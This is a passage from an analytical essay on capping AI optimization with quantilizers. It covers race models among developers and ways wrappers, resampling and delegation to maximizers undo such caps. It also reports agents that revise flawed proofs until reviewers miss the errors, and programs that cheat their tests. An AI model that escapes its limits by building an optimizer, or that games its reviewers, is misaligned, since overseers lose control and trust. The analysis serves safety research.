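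### Capping only the high-stakes decisions

That exception suggests a reply to the objection that limits apply uniformly, which is to use strict caps only for high-stakes decisions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with normally distributed scores, and 20 of them are high-stakes. Without strict caps, it would use q = 0.001 throughout. Tightening every decision to q = 0.1 loses an expected 1.61 standard deviations per decision, or about 1,600 in total. Tightening only the 20 high-stakes decisions loses about 32 in total.

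The selective cap has less of an advantage if the high-stakes decisions also produce most of the value. If those 20 decisions account for half of what the agent can contribute, the selective cap gives up half as much value as the uniform one. This may well be true of a grid operator, since changes that could cause a blackout can often prevent one too.

The safety of a selective cap depends on how much harm the operators correctly locate. Assume that harm adds up decision by decision. If the 20 flagged decisions account for 99% of the harm in ordinary practice, expected harm is at most

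0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9

times the base level, which is about twice the bound for a uniform cap at q = 0.1. If they account for only 90%, the bound rises to 109. The harm that the operators miss is multiplied by the looser setting, so even a fairly good classification can lose most of the protection.

Operators also need to flag whole decisions rather than individual actions. If the cap applied only to actions labelled dangerous, the agent could search freely among the rest and would tend to pick any dangerous action the labels had missed. For example, the grid agent might face a strict cap on editing the safety controls but find that editing a configuration file has the same effect. The cap would also miss harm that builds up from many harmless-looking steps, as in the earlier case of a hundred small changes that together let a program detect its test.

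Google DeepMind's researchers favour other selective limits. In the same paper, they suggest an agent could ask for approval before consequential actions, such as an expensive purchase. They also discuss "bounded autonomy", which confines a system to well-defined tasks and a fixed set of resources. They think this might lose little value, because work such as finding cures for diseases needs deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. They expect some resistance, since users have to give more instructions and may prefer capable agents that interrupt them less.

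All these designs rely on someone recognizing high stakes in advance. Engineers can do this in a well-understood setting, such as managing a data centre's workload, by defining a safe range and letting the system optimize within it. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would work for general-purpose agents, because the real world usually offers very many ways to achieve the same thing. Unlike an outright ban, a selective quantilizer still allows ordinary actions in flagged decisions, so it loses less performance when too many are flagged.

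### Capping only some effects

Targeted-impact quantilization, the variant that MIRI mentions, takes a different route by limiting impact only within a chosen domain. A simple version, which need not match Taylor's own construction, shows what this could achieve. Let x stand for an action's effect on the protected domain, and let p(x) be how often ordinary practice produces that effect. The system may choose any action it likes, provided that

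Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every effect x.

If all unmodelled harm depends only on x, the earlier proof still holds with effects in place of actions, and expected harm is at most 1/q times the base level. The system can take the highest-scoring action among those with the same effect on the protected domain.

For the grid agent, x might be the settings of the protective shutdowns. Suppose engineers leave them unchanged in 99% of their programs and loosen them in 1%. At q = 0.1, the agent can loosen them at most 10% of the time. It can also leave them unchanged and search every possible program for the best one, even a program that engineers would write once in a trillion attempts. If a task requires a program that rare, an ordinary quantilizer would need a harm bound of a trillion to solve it, while the targeted version could solve it with a bound of 10, as long as some successful program leaves the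 shutdown settings unchanged.

This gain comes entirely from the assumption about where harm can arise. If the operators cannot rule out harm through any part of an action, x has to describe the whole action, and the rule becomes an ordinary quantilizer. That may explain why *Quantilizers and Generative Models* could not identify how the targeted version differed.

The assumption is strong, because outside the protected domain the agent is a full maximizer. A program that cheats its simulation tests without touching the shutdown settings would face no limit. The agent also has to predict x correctly, and its search will favour programs whose effects it underestimates. Yudkowsky saw the same weakness in measures of side effects.

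A targeted cap therefore suits a system that could cause disaster in only a few known ways, each of which the operators can measure reliably. It suits an agent with general access to computers and people much less well. Whoever chooses the protected effects also decides how much performance is lost, because removing an effect from the list lets the agent search more widely at the same q.

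## Why a competitor would choose a looser setting

An operator who can adjust a cap decides how much performance to give up, but usually bears only part of the harm that a loose setting causes. The model below uses hypothetical figures to show how much this can matter.

### The operator's choice of q

Let s be the value to the operator of one standard deviation of proxy score. Let k be the unmodelled harm per action, under the base distribution, that the operator expects to pay for. A cautious operator who plans for the worst case picks q to maximize

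s × M(q) − k/q,

where M(q) is the average score of the top fraction q, in standard deviations. Cutting q by 1% raises M(q) by about 1% of its distance from the cutoff score t(q), and the harm term by about 1% of k/q. The best setting is where these two changes balance, so that s × [M(q) − t(q)] = k/q, or

k/s = q × [M(q) − t(q)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which a random action exceeds the cutoff, counting as zero any action that falls short. The condition is therefore Weitzman's stopping rule from the Pandora's Box problem, with k/s as the cost of opening a box.

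If scores are normally distributed, the right-hand side is 0.0473 at q = 0.1 and 0.0034 at q = 0.01, a ratio of about 14. Suppose one standard deviation is worth $1,000 per task, and ordinary practice causes $47 of unmodelled harm per task. An operator who bears all of that harm chooses q = 0.1. An operator who bears one fourteenth of it, about $3.40, chooses q = 0.01. The looser setting earns the second operator another $910 per task, but it raises the worst-case harm by about $300 for that operator and almost $4,000 for everyone else.

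Only the ratio k/s matters, so an operator who bears all the harm would make the same move to a looser setting if s, the value of an extra standard deviation, became 14 times as large. Competition can raise s, for example when the best product takes most of the market.

How far a competitor would loosen the setting depends on the tail of the score distribution. In each row below, an operator who bears all the harm would choose q = 0.1.

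| Distribution of scores | q chosen by an operator who bears 1/14 of the harm | Harm bound, as a multiple of the base level |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.027 | 37 |
| Normal | 0.01 | 100 |
| Exponential | 0.007 | 140 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 0.0005 | 1,960 |

### A visible gain and a rare harm

The calculation assumes that the operator knows k. In practice, the operator sees the gain in score almost immediately and may never see the harm. If scores are normally distributed, ten tasks at q = 0.1 and ten at q = 0.01 would be enough to clearly show the difference of 0.91 standard deviations.

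Suppose that ordinary practice causes a disaster once in a million tasks, and that the quantilizer causes disasters as often as its bound allows. A trial of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of having no disasters at q = 0.1, a 90% chance at q = 0.01 and a 37% chance at q = 0.001. An operator who loosens the cap by lowering q after every clean trial would probably get through the first two trials and conclude that the cap had been too strict.

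A competitor can loosen the limit more easily in small steps. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.09 adds about 0.05 standard deviations to performance and raises the harm bound only from 10 to about 11. Starting from 0.1, twenty-two steps that each cut q by 10% bring q below 0.01.

The sudden failure that *Embedded Agency* warns of could happen this way. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the acceptable level of risk "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance". In their version, the operator estimates the proxy's average error c under the base distribution, picks the level of risk r, and sets q = c/r. Accepting more risk loosens the cap, and the test results may not show that r is now too high.

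Experience at a tight setting is a poor guide to a loose one. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. These mechanisms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. Simple noise, which causes the winner's curse in best-of-n, appears early. With stronger selection, the system may leave the range of ordinary cases in which the proxy was accurate, or select options that manipulate the proxy. An operator who has learned to correct for noise has no evidence about these later failures.

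One reply is to derive q from theory, since people may be less tempted to change a derived setting than a hand-picked one. This probably helps a little, because anyone who wants a looser cap has to dispute a calculation. But a formula such as q = c/r needs an estimate of c, which is hard to check when errors are rare. An engineer who lowers that estimate by a factor of ten also lowers q by a factor of ten, without changing the formula.

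### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also models the choices of the operator's rivals, who have so far appeared only through s. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

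A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level, since the AI still has to succeed. The team also had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

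safety level = µ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ raises it, because differences in skill then decide most races and cutting precautions rarely changes the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 2.

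| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2.

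However, public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. Adding teams can also reduce the danger slightly when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

For an optimization cap, µ corresponds to how much developers differ in skill relative to what they could gain by loosening the cap. If scores are normally distributed, loosening from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 would seldom change the winner when developers' systems are typically five standard deviations apart, but often would when they are half a standard deviation apart. If scores are heavy-tailed, developers gain far more by loosening, so the race is more dangerous.

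The teams also do worse by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which studies pledges to share extreme profits from AI, uses this race to calculate each team's expected payoff. With five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 and no information, the safety level is 0.4 and each team's expected payoff is 0.08. That payoff would be 0.20 if all five chose complete safety. No team can reach that result alone, because raising its own safety level mostly makes the other teams more likely to win.

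### When safer methods lead to more risk

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues in which developers trade safety against performance. If researchers find a way to make systems safer at any given level of performance, developers may use it to build riskier, higher-performing systems and outcompete their rivals. This risk compensation can cancel the whole safety benefit.

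Even without a rival, an operator could loosen a cap when ordinary practice becomes less harmful. At the operator's best setting of q, the harm bound k/q equals s × [M(q) − t(q)]. Suppose a better base distribution halves the harm of ordinary practice, from $47 to about $24 per task. If scores are normally distributed and the operator bears all the harm, the operator loosens the cap from q = 0.1 to about 0.056. The bound on total harm then falls from $473 to $425, a reduction of 10% instead of the 50% it would have been with q still at 0.1.

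If the base harm is halved and scores are exponential, the operator loosens the setting until the bound returns to its original value, because the gap between the average and the cutoff is the same at every q. With the Pareto scores used earlier, the same halving doubles the bound. With uniform scores, which have a ceiling, the bound falls by 29%.

Some developers may already be at a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation gives this as the condition for safety research to reduce risk reliably, because these developers can't easily turn extra safety into extra performance. Developers who hold back out of concern for safety have more room to make that trade. Modeling Cooperation adds that total risk increases, as in the Pareto case, only under restrictive assumptions in its own model, and that such an increase is unlikely in practice.

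Whether close competition is dangerous also depends on how much performance developers lose by making their AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who divide computing between performance and safety. When safety reduces performance only a little, they keep safety high even if their capabilities are similar. When it reduces performance a lot, subsidies that bring a weaker developer closer to the leader make both cut back on safety. Developers in a close race might therefore keep a cap that reduces performance by 1% but drop one that reduces it much more.

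### When rivals hold back

Competitors can also restrain each other if they can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that continually choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but permanent joint restraint is not if the firms start level. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible. If the risk is high, restraint remains an equilibrium but unrestricted racing does not. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint.

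Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the earlier race model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, each team chooses once, so it can use information only to judge whether cutting precautions will pay. When firms can react, they can also use information to respond to a rival that cheats, which makes cheating less attractive. Developers change their systems repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to the choice of how tightly to cap an AI's optimization, provided that rivals can tell when someone loosens the cap.

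Firms could choose looser settings because they ignore harm to others, which lowers k, or because they want to beat a rival, which raises s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two motives in a model of three AI laboratories. The laboratories start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. They would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe, under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff.

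Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes over 90% of this gap in risk. The share depends on the order of removal, because laboratories that ignore part of the hazard give more weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% in a scenario where racing carries a 25% risk. These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured. Gan took the main scenario's risk and duration from another group's worked example, then chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at an assumed speed.

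The same two motives can combine to lower q. If three firms each count a third of the harm, k/s falls by a factor of three, and each firm lowers q from 0.1 to about 0.039. If rivalry also makes each standard deviation five times as valuable, they lower it to just under 0.01.

Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. A developer who keeps a strict cap alone would therefore give up performance without making the industry much safer. A rule that binds everyone keeps the competition roughly even and removes most of each developer's private reason to object.

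### How people behave in a race

These models assume that competitors choose by calculation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how 338 people behaved in a two-player race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. As in *To regulate or not*, a race model from 2019, the risk fell on the player who took it.

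The researchers had predicted that players would choose the unsafe option less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. People were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one, with odds 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the baseline case of the fullest statistical models. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only some analyses.

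The findings about rivals and position came from exploratory analyses, and a short game for individuals is a weak guide to what a company would do. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that a developer would set q by weighing harm alone. A developer that sees a rival loosen its setting may do the same, even if its own estimate of the harm has not changed.

### Cost as lost lead time

The further ahead a developer is, the more performance it can lose to a cap before its position changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month, so a loss of performance can be expressed as months of progress.

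According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had previously led for about a year. At the average rate of progress, seven weeks adds about 2 points, so a leading model would typically lose its position if a cap lowered its score by more than that. This estimate is rough because time at the top does not directly measure the margin over the second-best model.

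Other leads are longer. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

| Lead | Length | Points at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
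| Median time at the top of the index | 7 weeks | about 2 |
| Best closed models over best open-weight models | 4 months | about 5 |
| American models over Chinese models | 7 months | about 9 |

The second row probably understates how much a closed developer could give up. The gap Epoch AI measured directly was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, also suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lead also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

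A closed developer might therefore keep a cap that lowers its model's score by 4 points and stay ahead of every open-weight model, but lose first place to another closed developer. A customer choosing between two closed products may care about a 2-point difference, although the index cannot reliably detect one that small. GPT-5.5's score of 158.2, for example, has an uncertainty range of 155.4 to 165.8. No published test appears to measure how much a quantilizer or a satisficer would lower a model's score on this index.

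A slowdown in research also differs from a one-time loss in a product because it keeps shrinking the developer's lead. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who cares about safety and has a competitor a year behind, and gives the example of a safety measure that might slow all the developer's work by 20%. At that rate, the developer loses one month of lead every five months. A one-year lead would last five years, a four-month lead 20 months, and a seven-week lead about eight months. A developer who caps the systems it uses for its own research may therefore have to loosen the cap well before one who caps only its products, even if both start with the same lead.

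### Reasons to keep a cap tight

Competition does not always favour looser settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result. A participant in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, suggests that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all.

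Liability raises the share of harm that the operator pays for. In the example with normal scores, raising that share from one fourteenth to half leads the operator to choose q = 0.056 instead of 0.01, which lowers the harm bound from 100 times the base level to 18 times. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they bore some of society's losses from a disaster.

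But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a disaster costs $14 billion and the responsible company has $1 billion, it bears one fourteenth of the harm however strict the law is. Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. Liability should therefore work best for moderate, traceable failures, such as an agent that deletes a client's records.

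Customers harmed by the loopholes can push developers towards a tighter cap. If a company buys software that passes its tests by exploiting loopholes, it has to repair that software, and it will pay less for the next version if it discovers the reason. The developer then bears part of the harm through lower prices. Where strong selection lowers true value, the tighter setting is the better product, and competition would favour it as long as buyers test for honest work instead of comparing only test scores, which rewards the looser setting.

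Reputation can make a developer more cautious than liability alone would, since a single public failure may cost it years of future sales. This threat is strongest for a successful company. A developer that is about to fail is the most tempted to loosen the limits, since it may have much to gain from a higher score, and reputation restrains it least because it has few future sales to lose.

An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, proposes that developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. Members would use it to police each other, set minimum standards and work together on safety research. Because they would share the cost of each other's accidents, each would have a reason to object when another loosened the limits on its AI's optimization.

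The insurer would need to inspect the members' systems directly, because a higher test score could come from either a better model or a lower q. Redwood Research notes that when outsiders press a developer for safety measures, how easily a measure can be verified affects whether they can get it. A quantile setting is easy to state, but checking it requires access to the base distribution and the software that selects the actions.

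## How extra search around a capped system undoes the cap

An inspector could confirm that a model runs at q = 0.1 and still not know how strongly the finished product selects its actions, because the setting limits each call to the model separately. A wrapper, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and chooses among the results, can make the product's selection much stronger while every call stays within the cap.

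### The best of k capped draws

Suppose a wrapper draws k outputs from a quantilizer and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. On each draw, action a comes up with a probability of at most p(a)/q. The wrapper can keep a only if at least one of the k draws produced it, so

chance of a ≤ k × p(a)/q.

Expected unmodelled harm is therefore at most k/q times the base level. At q = 0.1, taking the best of 100 draws instead of one raises the bound from 10 to 1,000 times the base level.

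The draws fall evenly across the top fraction q of the base distribution, so the best of k draws is, on average, at the top q/(k + 1). For 100 draws at q = 0.1, that is about the top 0.1%. The table shows the results for normally distributed scores.

| Draws from a quantilizer at q = 0.1 | Harm bound | Average position of the pick | Average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | top 5% | 1.76 |
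| 10 | 100 | top 0.9% | 2.53 |
| 100 | 1,000 | top 0.1% | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | top 0.01% | 3.85 |

A single quantilizer with a bound of 1,000 averages 3.37, so the wrapper in the third row performs nearly as well as a system with a cap a hundred times looser.

The bound is a worst case, but the three-program example comes close to it. A quantilizer at q = 0.5 produces the cheating program 4% of the time. The best of ten such draws is the cheating program 34% of the time, and the bound is 40%. Average true value falls from 0.88 to 0.73, slightly below the average for ordinary practice with no selection.

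A wrapper that takes the best of many draws gains more when the cap is tighter. If scores are normally distributed, taking the best of 100 draws adds 1.0 standard deviation at q = 0.001, 1.5 at q = 0.1 and 2.5 at q = 1, the tightest setting, where the model only imitates. Tightening the cap also can't make up for unlimited draws, because even at q = 1 a wrapper with 1,000 draws raises the bound to 1,000.

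### Counting selection in bits

Logarithms turn these factors into sums. Keeping the best of k draws adds up to log₂ k bits of selection to the quantilizer's own:

total bits = log₂(1/q) + log₂ k.

A setting of q = 0.1 allows 3.3 bits and 100 draws add 6.6, so two thirds of the selection happens outside the cap.

A quantilizer also performs about as well, on any goal, as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant number of bits. The optimizer can match the quantilizer by using a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. About one entry in every 1/q lies in the top fraction q, so one very probably appears within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. The optimizer only has to send that entry's number, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits.

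In the other direction, suppose the optimizer sends the best strategy that n bits can describe. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, it gives that strategy a probability of at least 2^−(n + c) for some constant c. A quantilizer with q = 2^−(n + c) then draws only strategies that score at least as well. Human behaviour may not favour short descriptions, so this half of the argument is less secure for a quantilizer based on people.

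At q = 0.1, the capped system performs about as well as a brilliant planner who can only choose from about ten ordinary plans. A wrapper that draws from the system 100 times lengthens the list to about a thousand. The harm bound carries over to this planner only if the listed plans are random draws from the base distribution. An optimizer that uses its bits to write its own program could produce something that almost never occurs in ordinary practice.

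Selection builds up faster when a wrapper searches at intermediate steps. Suppose the wrapper keeps the best of ten draws at each step of a three-step task. Each step can become 10/0.1 = 100 times likelier than in ordinary practice, so a particular sequence of three steps can become a million times likelier, which is 20 bits of selection from 30 draws. If the wrapper instead used those 30 draws to produce ten complete answers and kept the best, the sequence could become 10,000 times likelier.

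### Users who ask again

The simplest wrapper is a user who rejects answers until one is good enough. This user acts like a satisficer, whose expected harm grows with the average number of draws. If one answer in 20 is good enough, the bound on expected harm at q = 0.1 rises from 10 to 200.

Extra search can undo a cap without anyone intending it. If 100 engineers each ask a capped system once for a repair program, and their manager adopts the program with the best test results, the company has taken the best of 100.

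How extra search affects true value depends on what people select for. An engineer who reads each program and rejects those that cheat will remove some that the cap let through. But rerunning the system until the tests pass gives it more chances to produce a program that passes by exploiting a loophole in the tests.

Many products also let users set how much a model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results by effort setting on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. With ARC Prize's standard test software, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off, however, it scored 35.2%, which is higher than its score at low effort.

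Reasoning for longer is different from drawing more answers, and a cap on the final answer might not reflect the extra reasoning. If the base distribution consists of the model's own answers, a higher effort setting replaces it with a distribution of more capable answers. The factor 1/q stays the same, but the base harm it multiplies may change.

### Developers who add search and judging

Developers can automate the whole process. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), by the independent researcher Johan Land, describes a wrapper for a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver gets two guesses to infer the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. Land had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some from text, some from images and some by writing code. Three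 further calls to GPT-5.2 then judged the candidates. Each call read all the candidates' reasoning together and picked the two it rated highest, and a points system turned these picks into two guesses.

In February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for the system, then the highest on the leaderboard, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, at the same reasoning setting, solved 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. The wrapper added 20 percentage points for about 20 times the price, although failed requests inflated the bill and some of the gain came from combining different models. Land's comparison with standalone models includes Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but that model was running inside a wrapper by the company Poetiq.

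In Land's records of a separate run on public puzzles, at least one candidate was correct on 144 of 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. Without the judges, a simple vote among the candidates would have solved seven fewer. On one of those seven, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer and eight gave another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate.

A cap would work against this, because picking a lone answer out of 29 is the kind of selection that makes rare outputs common. A wrapper that takes a vote and returns the most common answer can instead make rare loopholes rarer, at least on tasks where answers can match exactly. For example, an output with a 2% chance per draw appears at least twice in three draws only about 0.12% of the time.

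The judges could also write their own answers. They did so 17 times in the public run, and one of those answers solved a grid that all the candidates had failed. The k/q bound assumes that the wrapper returns one of its draws, so it does not cover answers the judges write.

A second example is a Google DeepMind system described in *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026). A coordinating agent divides a mathematical problem among parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write programs and attempt proofs, while reviewer agents look for errors. In May 2026, the team reported that the system had solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on, had scored 19%.

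Extra search explains only part of that gap. Epoch AI entered the problems itself and kept them from the developers, but the test conditions were not its usual ones. The co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on model calls, whereas Epoch AI's standard software limits how much text a model can generate. Some of the co-mathematician's agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system.

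Zheng and colleagues also saw the system overoptimize for its reviewers' approval. When an agent could not repair a flawed argument, repeated revision sometimes produced a version whose errors the reviewer no longer detected. The researchers call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and consider it relatively rare. Revising until the reviewers approved was enough to cause this bias, without any training to deceive them.

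Software around a model can also change its score without selecting among answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The same two features roughly tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

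These results concern memory and are not evidence about search. The second harness cost less, and on the games solved in both it used 49% fewer tokens, the units in which models read and write text. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the second harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the first by 34 points. Memory could still matter for a cap, because once a harness carries plans from one call to the next, the calls form a single long task. A separate cap on each call then no longer limits harm that comes from combinations of steps.

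None of the models in these tests was capped, so the gains of 20 and 29 points show what wrappers add to models that already select freely. By the calculation for normal scores, a capped model would gain more from the same number of extra draws. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### An agent that delegates to a maximizer

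A capped agent with access to a computer might bring in stronger optimization by building a maximizer or handing its task to one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong, argues that this could be a satisficer's easiest plan. The agent would expect a maximizer of its score to do at least as well as a satisficer, unless others penalize maximizers for being maximizers. Rewriting itself is the easier way to reach the threshold if the rewrite is simple and the direct route is complicated.

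A commenter gave a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can accept nine or decline them and receive ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would wait for the ten, so its expected total is nine. Another commenter noted that an agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance could plan to decline the nine without rewriting itself. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that such an agent would already be behaving like a maximizer.

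Yudkowsky makes the point more generally in his Arbital entry. Satisficing is reflectively consistent, meaning a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing and would accept a plan to build another satisficer. But it is not reflectively stable, because a satisficer may equally accept a plan to build a maximizer. There is also no clear line between using a tool and adding an optimizer, since even a thermostat steers part of the world towards a target. He makes an exception for a system that runs only on fixed, known satisficing algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

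In MIRI's summary, Taylor replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer has no threshold for a delegated plan to pass, and it rarely draws plans that are bizarre under the base distribution. If engineers hand control to a maximizer in one plan out of a million, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand plans. A user who takes the best of 100 plans from the quantilizer raises that limit to one in a hundred.

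The reply also holds only if delegation is rare in ordinary practice, which is less likely now that engineers routinely run search programs and assign work to AI agents. If 5% of the plans in the base distribution hand the task to an unrestricted optimizer, a quantilizer at q = 0.05 could choose such a plan every time.

When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, he thought this kind of delegation would be hard to demonstrate in existing machine learning systems. A mild version is now easy to find. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with software that let it run its own code, the model wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it built separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols. The tools were narrow, and ARC Prize saw no attempt to leave the restricted environment. But a base distribution taken from such a model would contain many plans that begin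 by building an optimizer.

Operators could remove those plans from the base distribution if they could recognize them, but that is difficult because a harmless planner and a dangerous one may start with similar code. Yudkowsky's alternative is to count the optimizing power of anything the agent builds against the agent's own limit. The agent could then build another system only if that system were as mild as itself.

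### Capping the final choice

The same accounting can apply to wrappers. A developer would count every draw that competes for a decision and apply the cap to the final choice. One way is the sampling rule that Sriraman and Block analysed, which draws N outputs from the base distribution and picks at random among the best m. The system picks any given draw with a probability of at most 1/m, and action a appears N × p(a) times on average, so

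chance of a ≤ (N/m) × p(a).

Picking among the best 10 of 100 draws therefore has a bound of 10, compared with 100 for keeping only the best one.

A cap can reduce performance considerably. If Land's system picked at random among the judges' top three of 29 candidates, its bound would be about 10. One guess would then be right at most a third of the time on the puzzle with a single correct candidate.

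Adding a second cap on top of the first loosens the limit. If a quantilizer at q = 0.1 selects outputs and a wrapper then picks at random from the best 10% of them, the bound on expected harm rises from 10 times that of the base distribution to 100 times. The developer therefore has to know how each part of the system selects outputs.

| What the wrapper does | Bound relative to ordinary practice |
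|---|---|
| Returns a single draw | 10 |
| Picks at random among the best 10 of 100 draws | 100 |
| Keeps the best of 100 draws | 1,000 |
| Keeps the best of 10 draws at each of three steps | 1,000,000 |
| Gives 100 draws to an uncapped model that writes a new answer | None |

Draws count toward k only if they compete for the same choice. If a million customers each ask a question and use the first answer, k is 1 for each customer. A company that serves a model over the internet could store its answer to each question and return the same one when the user asks again. This would stop simple resampling, but a user could get a fresh draw by changing a few words. To prevent this, the company would need to recognize rephrased questions across accounts, and it would sometimes refuse a second answer to people with a good reason to want one.

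A company may also see only part of the search. Of the 29 candidates in Land's full set, 21 came from OpenAI's model, seven from Google's and one from Anthropic's. OpenAI's servers handled the complete set only when the judges read it. For the verified run, ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI retains no data, so OpenAI could not have counted the draws afterwards. A cap on the final choice would therefore have needed Land's cooperation, or an agreement among three competing companies to share information about their customers' requests.

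### Why open weights defeat a system-level cap

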